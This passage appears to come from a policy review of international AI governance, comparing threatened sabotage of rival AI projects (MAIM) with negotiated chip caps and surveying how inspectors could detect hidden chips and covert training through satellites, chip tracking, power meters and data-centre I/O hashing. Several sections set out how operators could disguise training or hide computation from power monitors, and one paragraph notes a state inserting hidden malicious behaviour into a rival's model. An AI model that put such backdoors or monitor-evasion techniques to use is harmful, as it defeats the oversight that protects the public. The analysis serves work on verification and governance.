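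Deleting the model wouldn't solve this, because training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody has a way to prove to another government that none survives. Barnett concludes that inspectors would have to check how people were using AI as well as what they were training, even on small groups of chips. This would be much more intrusive, and it might not work if copies had already spread.

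Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips to deal with training spread across many small sites. With common methods, each site must hold a whole copy of the model, and training takes several times as much memory as running it. A memory limit could therefore prevent small sites from training a very large model together, even if they had enough time. Engineers might respond by dividing each model among several sites, so the limit would probably delay such training more than prevent it.

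Barnett assumed in August 2026 that existing models were not yet dangerous in this sense, but he reported that AI companies were racing to automate AI research. If a widely available model could already do much of that research, it would no longer be safe to let people use existing AI freely, which would greatly weaken the main reason for keeping the chips running.

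## Deterrence by threatened sabotage against negotiated caps

The treaties described so far can work only if the governments that control most AI chips agree to them. In March 2025, Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (formerly chief executive of Google) and Wang (Scale AI) published a deterrence strategy that could begin without an agreement. Under this strategy, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they would expect rivals to sabotage it.

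MAIM does not cap chips or training. A country could own millions of chips and train a model of any size, as long as no rival mistook the work for a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for governments to track AI chips, but in a separate part on nonproliferation, to keep the chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Another part covers staying competitive in AI, which would probably mean building more data centres.

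### The argument and the escalation ladder

The reasoning behind MAIM runs as follows:

1. If a rival builds superintelligence, other states' survival is in danger, whether or not the rival can control it.
2. Those states can see the project while there is still time to act.
3. They can disable it at a cost they can bear.
4. Knowing this, no state makes the attempt.

The clearest trigger in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A government that detected one would start with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This escalation ladder gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough.

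Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to critics and listed several measures to make this arrangement more stable. Governments would:

- tell each other which AI projects they would consider a threat, and keep discussing where the limits are;
- make clear how their responses would escalate;
- avoid protecting their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as preparation for a bid;
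- introduce inspections and other means of verification.

The original strategy also recommends building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

MAIM is both a prediction that states will deter each other by threatening sabotage and a recommendation that they do so. Some participants in the debate have confused the two. A critic who thinks the sabotage won't happen is rejecting the prediction, but someone could accept the prediction and still consider the result too dangerous to encourage.

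### Would one country's superintelligence threaten the others?

A country that controlled a superintelligence could use it to develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and perhaps to disable their nuclear forces. If a country lost control of one, the result could be disaster for everyone, so Hendrycks and his co-authors think even allies would have reason to fear a reckless project.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate. In April 2025 they put China about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal a leading model if it wanted to. They also expected nuclear powers to be able to protect their weapons from AI-assisted attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI did the research, because each generation of AI would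 speed up the development of the next. They say that most frontier companies are planning for this, and that a government can't base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a slower and less even transition, with superintelligence emerging through many small steps and reaching some fields long before others. Even a brilliant AI would need time to validate its discoveries and get products made. In his view, no single advance would therefore give one country complete superiority.

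This is plausible for weapons that need testing and manufacturing, but less so for cyberattacks, which need no factory. It also gives only limited reassurance about a rival losing control of its AI. Mazarr treats such accidents as a series of separate dangers that countries should prepare for. That approach works only if the early accidents are small enough for countries to survive and learn from.

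Deterrence depends as much on what leaders believe as on whether they are right. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American national security analysts already understand these dangers, and assume that their Chinese counterparts do too. Mazarr finds little sign that either government expects a sudden, decisive defeat. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts view AI as a gradual competition, in which using models matters as much as having the best one.

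### Can a government see the bid in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why a government might misjudge a rival's progress:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress if much of it comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025 partly for this reason.
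- A breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may contribute to the work.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, especially if the information would also help the spies' own country build superintelligence.

A government could therefore miss a real bid or attack a harmless project, and even a fairly good intelligence service could often make the second mistake. Suppose a rival has 100 large data centres and five of them are part of a secret bid. If analysts flag 80% of those five and 10% of the other 95, they will flag about 14 sites, of which about ten are harmless, so an attack based on those warnings alone would usually hit a harmless site.

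David Abecassis, who helped write the agreement by Scher and colleagues, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a country could keep moving towards a recursion without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack, because developers automate AI research gradually. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge such a model from a distance, when even the model's developers can't fully predict its abilities. Abecassis gives these as his own views, not the institute's.

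Abecassis also cites the view that a recursion could finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence. If those projections proved too optimistic, they say, inspections could help governments commit to an earlier limit.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws, too, often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour.

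This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact threshold, but it doesn't solve Arnold's problem. Everyone can see when a power grid fails, and only the response is uncertain. But the victim of a recursion may not know whether it is happening. Vague threats probably work much less well when the forbidden act is invisible.

### Can sabotage stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, security at most laboratories is poor, and hardware supply chains are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its research.

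In March 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, published its first detailed response to MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. In Mazarr's later summary of their objection, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

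Cyberattacks also have limits, since a developer whose training run is corrupted can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. According to Abecassis, the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he describes, players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work without stopping it. He concedes that a handful of exercises is a small sample.

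How much sabotage is enough depends on how many chips survive. A country left with a working cluster of 100,000 H100s could still match the total computation of the largest training runs of late 2025 in about 58 days, running at half of peak 8-bit speed. Racing to superintelligence would presumably take much more than one such run, so destroying most of the chips would still cause a serious delay. But rebuilding a large data centre might take only four months to a year if the country could get new chips.

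An attacker could also make a rival distrust its own AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious behaviour into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work. Either tactic would be cheaper than bombing a data centre and could be hard to undo, although a claim without evidence might not worry anyone for long.

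Any of these attacks could start a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They add that governments currently see AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. When the RAND researchers called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this described the bid for dominance better than the attempt to stop it.

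*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and cyber defences could make frontier projects very resistant to covert sabotage and hacking. Governments would then have only missile threats left, without the milder steps on the escalation ladder that were intended to prevent a war.

### Would the threat discourage the attempt?

The RAND researchers argued that a government might have little to lose by ignoring the threat, because it would lose its AI project whether it obeyed or was successfully sabotaged. Abecassis likewise thinks that a delay alone wouldn't deter a government that expected to win world dominance, or feared that somebody else would.

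To deter a government that values superintelligence highly, sabotage alone would have to succeed almost every time. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 times the project's cost and cares only about the average outcome. The attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of surviving sabotage, so saboteurs would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to deter it. If the attempt also brought penalties worth 49 times the project's cost, whether or not it succeeded, they would need to succeed only half the time.

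Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment. Deterrence researchers distinguish denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the act succeeds. They generally consider denial more stable and less likely to cause escalation. If sabotage can only delay an AI project, the deterring government has to threaten harm unrelated to AI, which increases the danger of a wider war.

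The calculation leaves out risk aversion, which could make deterrence easier. Abecassis acknowledges that risk-averse leaders might refuse a gamble that looks good on average, especially one likely to waste an enormous investment and start a conflict. Fear of falling behind could push other leaders to take it. He also expects neither the United States nor China to be content with second place.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if a determined rival kept going. Threats could steer the rival away from the most dangerous methods, especially automated AI research. Protecting the project would take money and staff away from research. If the rival ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, other governments would at least know its intentions. These benefits would slow a race and make it easier to understand, but they fall short of the deterrence claimed in the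 original argument.

Delaney reviewed the exchange and estimated a chance of about 25% that MAIM would work against the United States. He reached this figure by multiplying three estimates. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect that, he gave a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war.

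The estimates are personal judgements, and small changes to them change the result considerably. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Even 39% would be too low to justify relying on MAIM alone. A one-in-four chance of a long delay could still be valuable to someone who expects disaster without it, unless the sabotage attempts were themselves likely to start a nuclear war.

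### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney list what made that threat credible. Each side could recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming and tell who had launched it. Enough weapons would survive to strike back, and they would almost certainly get through. Both governments understood this, and the weapons were unlikely to act on their own. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM clearly lacks several of these features and may lack the rest.

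A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain the importance of retaliation. For a nuclear power, the smallest prize that would justify a first strike is:

V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is what the attacker loses by acting at all. If I is 1 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the enemy would be justified by a prize of about 112. With a 10% chance, the prize would have to be about 9,000. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore give both sides a strong reason to wait.

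In the model of the AI race, by contrast, the winner could dominate the loser so completely that retaliation would be impossible. If the winner lost control of its AI, both would be ruined. Waiting is therefore unsafe, and each side has a reason to move first. MAIM is meant to make waiting safer by letting the country that is behind sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. Whether that works again depends on being able to detect the project and stop it.

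Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. MAIM relies on striking before the threat is complete, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It doesn't require an arsenal that can survive a first strike, and a saboteur can slow a project without being identified. They therefore consider it unfair to judge MAIM by the requirements of nuclear retaliation.

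The point about anonymous attacks is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early sabotage can serve as a message that a rival has gone too far. For that to work, the rival has to know who sent the message and which activity provoked it. Anonymous sabotage of a cooling system might delay the project, but the owner would not learn from it where the limit is.

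Mazarr considers the difference from nuclear deterrence a reason to reject MAIM. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to do so. He and his RAND colleagues had warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

His alternative is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Both countries would also make their societies and data centres much harder to disable. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) developed a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. It would make the AI industry more resilient without slowing American progress. Both plans might reduce the risk of war, but they would leave companies free to train more capable models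 and do little to stop a company from building an AI it couldn't control.

### One data centre under both systems

The table compares MAIM with a negotiated cap on the chips each country may hold.

| | MAIM | Negotiated chip cap |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A bid for AI dominance | Holding more than the agreed number of H100-equivalents |
| What others need to know | What the rival's AI can do and how the rival is using it | How many chips the rival has |
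| Earliest clear warning | Usually after dangerous work has begun | When the extra chips leave the factory or reach a site |
| Consent | Not needed at first | Needed from every country the cap covers |

Suppose American satellites find that China is building a data centre with room for 500,000 H100s in a remote province. China doesn't explain what the centre is for. It could be for a national cloud service, like the one in Arnold's example, or for a secret race to superintelligence. Once running, it could do as much computation in about 12 days as the largest training runs of late 2025 used.

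Under MAIM, the building doesn't break any rule. American intelligence officers would try to learn what the chips were for by recruiting an employee or breaking into the company's network. They might hear that the developers planned to automate much of their research, but AI companies in both countries do that to some extent. The president's advisers would probably disagree with each other about whether this was the beginning of a recursion, and the president would have to decide.

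Waiting would bring better information, but it might let the project become too strong to stop. An early cyberattack on the cooling system could delay the project. But if the site turned out to be a cloud service, the United States would have damaged a civilian business, and China could retaliate against American data centres. China would know this in advance, so it might move the most sensitive work elsewhere or try to finish it sooner.

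China might instead invite American inspectors to see that the site was harmless, because it would prefer an inspection to an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this an important purpose of the threat. It would work best if the two governments had already agreed on how to conduct such a visit, since arranging one during a crisis could take longer than either side was willing to wait.

Suppose both countries have accepted a ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents and China has declared 4.7 million. The new site would bring its total to 5.2 million, so China would have to retire 200,000 H100-equivalents of older chips before installing the last of the new ones. Inspectors would check the new chips, watch the old ones being destroyed and update the register. They wouldn't need to know whether the site was for a cloud service or a superintelligence project.

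If China exceeded the limit, the violation would be clear before anyone used the extra chips. Both governments would have time for talks, further inspections and sanctions while workers were still connecting the servers. In a crisis, the cap's greatest advantage over MAIM is that a dispute over 200,000 chips is easier to settle than one over a rival's intentions, because the rival can remove the chips.

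But the cap would also permit a dangerous site as long as the total stayed within the limit, so a cap this high would still need a limit on use. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing, much as American intelligence would under MAIM, but the inspectors would have legal access to the site.

A hidden data centre would be a problem under both systems. It wouldn't be on the register, so American officials would have to rely on intelligence to find it. Under the treaty, they could at least ask to inspect a suspicious building. A refusal might not prove that the building contained chips, but it would be more informative than silence from a government that had never agreed to inspections.

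MAIM's main advantage is that the United States could start immediately, with the spies and cyber weapons it already has. A cap might take years to negotiate, and China might never sign. MAIM could also apply to countries outside a treaty. For a government that expects a superintelligence race within a few years, these are serious arguments for preparing threats while it tries to negotiate.

### From threats to a treaty

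Hendrycks's forum post *On the rationality of deterring ASI* says that voluntary pauses by companies can't change governments' desire for military advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to give those governments a reason to cooperate. A wary government wouldn't stop its own AI project without a way to detect and stop cheats. Governments could rely on spying and sabotage for this at first, and later add location-reporting chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

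Abecassis thinks the argument that threats of sabotage can secure inspections is partly circular. A government cannot make a credible threat unless it can tell when a rival crosses the line, and for a line such as automated AI research, it might need inspections to tell. The government could instead threaten harmless AI projects or other property until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis regards this as unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

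He suggests drawing the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A government can see a huge data centre without permission, so it could make a clear threat before it had inspectors there. This would amount to one state imposing a chip cap on another by threatening sabotage.

A red line set early in AI development, such as a limit on data centre size, would be much clearer than a ban on bids for dominance, but it would still need the consent of the states it restricts. If the United States threatened to attack Chinese data centres smaller than its own, China would see an attempt to preserve the American lead and would have good reason to resist. The threat would seem more legitimate if the United States accepted the same limit, but the two governments would then be negotiating a chip cap.

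One possible hybrid would put large clusters under an international body and keep sabotage as a last resort. Inspectors would handle routine checks, and other states would threaten to sabotage a site only if its government expelled the inspectors or refused them entry. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that defends MAIM suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. Those terms are close to the chip consolidation in the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

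Expelling inspectors would be a much better trigger for sabotage than an intelligence recursion, because everyone would know that it had happened. It would also reduce the chance of attacking a harmless site by mistake. A government might still expel inspectors for an unrelated reason, such as a spying scandal, so the treaty would need to allow time for replacements before anyone carried out a threat.

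Delaney thinks verification would largely determine whether a balance based on MAIM could last for years. Without it, each country would fear that the other had a secret project and be tempted to start one too. He also expects a China worried enough to attack American AI projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. If he is right, the threat of sabotage could make a treaty more likely, but both sides would first have to survive the period of threats.

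If a treaty combined negotiated caps with the threat of sabotage, an attacker could use its register of data centres to choose targets. Governments might therefore bury their data centres or surround them with air defences. Under MAIM, rivals could see this as preparation for a bid for AI dominance, so the treaty would have to say how much protection each site could have.

Resilience plans could make a chip treaty harder to enforce. Mazarr suggests hiding, dispersing and defending parts of the AI infrastructure so that a surprise attack could not destroy it. If both countries hid and scattered their chips, anyone enforcing a later treaty would have to find them, and Scher and colleagues already expect small groups of chips to be the hardest to locate. A government that wants to keep a chip treaty possible should rely more on backup power, better cybersecurity and visible defences than on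 concealment.

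## What inspectors could detect

Every limit described so far depends on detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks: keeping declared chips from forbidden use, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips. Inspectors could probably use existing methods to count the chips at large sites and track new ones, but they would struggle to find small hidden stocks. To check what declared chips compute, they would need access to the buildings, along with equipment that nobody has yet shown to work at full scale.

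Verifying a chip cap depends mostly on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, because inspectors at a declared site only have to count chips. Verifying a training threshold also requires them to check how the chips at declared sites are used. Governments relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need much of the same information but would have no right of access to the sites.

The table shows the main methods that Koopmanschap and Barten found in the four proposals with a training threshold.

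| Proposal | Declared chips | New chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Inspectors, cameras, slower links between chips | Factory tracking, production caps, export controls | None listed |
| Aguirre | Proofs of training, slower links, kill switches | Factory tracking, registry, usage reports | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | Inspectors, kill switches | Registry, usage reports | Satellites, aircraft, electricity records |
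| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors, cameras, monitoring on and off the chip, rerunning | Factory tracking, registry, export controls | Satellites, aircraft, electricity records, whistleblowers, interviews |

Neither of the first two plans includes an organised search for chips that a government hid before signing. The other four works compared focus on verification and include methods for all three tasks.

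### Finding hidden chips

Investigators can look for hidden chips by checking paperwork and the physical signs of a data centre. Epoch AI used both methods to locate the large sites that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 78% of the 20.2 million to their owners.

The 15% understates what governments could find, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites and had no power to demand answers. A government that knows who owns a chip can order the owner to say where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though it is a very loose one, since a million H100-equivalents would nearly match Colossus 2.

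Satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment makes it identifiable. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious. Smaller data centres lack this feature, as the table shows. The times in the table assume 8-bit precision and half of peak speed.

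| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 116 days | 317 years |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and intelligence agencies have better images than he did. But Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the cooling equipment gives a good physical reason to expect detection to become difficult at around that size.

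The risk from sites too small for satellites to find depends on the amount of computation at which the training ban starts. If it starts at 10^27 FLOP, one such site would need more than three years to break the ban, but ten working together could do it in about four months. If it starts at 10^24 FLOP, a single site one-hundredth as large could also break it in about four months.

The published limits on unmonitored computing are all well below what satellites can find. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring above 16 H100s. Measured in H100s running at full 8-bit speed, licensing would start at about 50 in *A Narrow Path* and about 500 in Aguirre's proposal. Even the largest of these limits is about a twentieth of the size that satellites reliably detect. To find sites this small, a government would have to rely almost entirely on declarations, sales records and informants.

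Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but the pictures show the same ordinary cooling units, and the aircraft need permission to fly over the country. Electricity records help mainly with larger data centres. A utility can detect a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If each team could check one site a week, checking 1,000 sites in a year would take about 20 teams, and checking 20,000 would take about 400.

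Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but only if sensors are nearby. Intercepted internet traffic is a weak clue, because in a training run the heavy traffic stays inside the data centre.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could keep sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. A whistleblower might be the best chance of finding a site that large, since it needs builders, suppliers and staff, while a room with 100 chips might need only a few trusted people.

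### Following new chips

If inspectors can track all new chips, they need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins. After that, any stock of hidden chips can only shrink as the chips wear out. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They also warn that a search for large buildings might miss training spread across small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored site, much as Scher and colleagues do, and having governments refuse most transfers to anyone outside the system. They expect these controls to be sufficient today because so few companies can make the parts. They argue that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and that a factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. They infer this from how the industry works rather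 than from a trial.

Tracking would also have to be very accurate. Chipmakers sold roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so losing track of 0.1% would leave 13,000 missing, more than enough for the 10-megawatt site in the table. Chip smuggling into China shows that export rules and ordinary sales records don't achieve that accuracy. Serial numbers and inspectors at the factories should make tracking much more accurate, but chips could still go missing on the way to a data centre.

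Once chips arrive, inspectors can count them and install cameras to check that they stay. Scher and Thiergart say that governments could start doing this immediately if inspectors had access. Aguirre instead proposes checking a chip's location by timing its replies. This would spare the owner most visits, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it seem to be somewhere else. Existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough to stop a government from extracting them.

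### How training differs from inference

At a declared site, inspectors have to establish whether the operator did the work it reported and whether the chips were used for anything else. Few methods can establish both. In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, including features built into chips, network taps, sensors outside the chips and reports from staff, so that a violator might have to defeat several of them.

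Power measurements can help inspectors tell training from inference because training draws power in a recognisable pattern. In each training step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), and the software calculates how each parameter should change (the backward pass), then makes those changes (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, while the update consists largely of moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. When many chips train one model, they also pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the power use of the whole data centre rises and falls in a rhythm that inference doesn't have.

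Researchers tested several ways of detecting these patterns in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar figures (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around a chip's power cables (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Both pairs trained software on recordings of AI training and other work, then tested it on new recordings.

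Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a cable probe but needed no examples of training. He recorded the work that an operator had declared, and the monitor flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre and looked for the once-a-second rhythm even when its speed drifted.

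| Test | What it covered | Training without disguise | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings from one H200 chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip | Nearly all detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
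| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected in a day, for the strongest disguise |

These are good results for a field that had hardly tested its methods against people trying to evade them, but none of the tests came close to the scale a treaty would require. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together, and the cable probes measured a single chip.

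Chip sensors are also easy to distrust, because the owner's software reads them and could report false figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method would work against a dishonest owner only if the chips had protection against tampering. It is more useful to a cloud company, which controls the machines and wants to know whether a customer is training a model. This would help with the licensing plans, where a customer might split a run among several providers. (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft agreement would need monitoring of this kind.)

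Deceiving inspectors is harder when they use their own probe, but somebody has to install and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98% by looking for the dip in power at the optimiser update. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28% to 69%, so a 100-day run would take 139 to 326 days.

### False alarms and bad recordings

A monitor that is right 98% of the time can still raise more false alarms than inspectors can check. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. At a data centre with 10,000 lawful jobs, that would mean about 300 false alarms.

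Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips raised an alarm together, as would happen during a large training run. But that would make it harder to notice a small run, which might be enough to exceed a low threshold.

The monitor's typical delay was three seconds. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take under three hours, and if the monitor worked as well on a large fleet, inspectors could stop the run long before it finished. An audit of declared work reveals a violation only after it has happened.

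Kimpson's method depends heavily on the original recording. When he left out a kind of lawful work, the monitor usually raised alarms almost constantly, which would at least alert inspectors to the mistake. Worse, some incomplete or corrupted recordings caused the monitor to miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely and occasionally test the monitor with work they knew to be training. That work would have to resemble the best-disguised training, because a monitor can catch obvious training and still miss training that is better hidden.

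Recordings also go out of date. When Kimpson used a recording from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, so he recommends recording over several sessions. The declared work in his test was one small model answering requests, reading prompts or sitting idle. A real operator may serve dozens of models and change them every week, and inspectors would need to record each new kind of work. The monitor can't distinguish training from any other undeclared job, so an alarm would justify questioning the operator but not accusing it.

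A meter for a whole building would need much less equipment. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough to detect training. The strongest of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but it rarely worked for a whole day. In small training experiments, it also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. This extra computing is a reason to use meters even if they sometimes fail.

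The simulated training run took up 90% of the data centre's peak power for AI work. A run using 1% of a large fleet would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary changes in customer demand. Other machines whose power use follows a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and the method hasn't yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre.

### How much hidden computing a power meter can miss

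To enforce a training threshold, inspectors have to know how much computing took place as well as what kind. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. Every operation, hidden or not, uses energy, but the amount on an Nvidia A100 chip ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format.

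Even if inspectors know the format of the declared work, its exact energy cost remains uncertain. An operator can do that work cheaply and spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations ≤ (D × declared operations + U) ÷ L

D is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation. U is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses apart from computing, and L is the lowest energy use of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

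Suppose declared 16-bit work takes up 42% of an A100's capacity. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden one could use as little as 0.51. Hidden operations equal to 90% of the chip's total capacity could then fit within the uncertainty about the declared work's energy use, and another 26% could fit within the uncertainty about other energy use. The total is 116% of capacity, which is possible because the hidden work could use a faster number format.

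That is the theoretical worst case, and perhaps nobody could achieve it. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity, which is still far too much for a treaty that relies on power readings alone.

Inspectors could reduce the fraction of computation that could be hidden in the worst case to 0.059, but only if they reran the declared work on similar chips and knew the clock speed of the monitored ones, which nobody can yet verify reliably. The hidden work would also have to use at least as much energy as the two kinds of AI computation measured. If the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, their owner could still hide about 1.8×10^26 FLOP in a year. That would be enough for about 180 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, but less than a fifth of one run of 10^27.

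### Network records and reruns

Inspectors could also monitor the cables between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider their plan to keep these links slow especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code. Inspectors would have to be at the site, however, to make sure that nobody adds another cable.

A more ambitious plan would record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Harack and colleagues called this kind of boundary a "digital perimeter". Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for it, which would work as follows:

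1. The device sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data say.
2. The inspectors keep the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask for the matching data.
4. A secure facility checks that the data match the hashes and that the declared work really produces them. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

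Inspectors could look for false records by checking a random sample, without repeating most of the work. If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

The device would let both governments watch the same signal through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. It is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They mainly aim to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of forbidden work out of the building. The device at the boundary wouldn't directly stop the work itself, so they suggest adding more taps inside the data centre.

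The last step, repeating declared work, appeared earlier in Shavit's 2023 proposal. Under that proposal, chips would keep logs that inspectors could check against an operator's account of its training. Inspectors could then repeat part of the declared run and see whether they got the same result.

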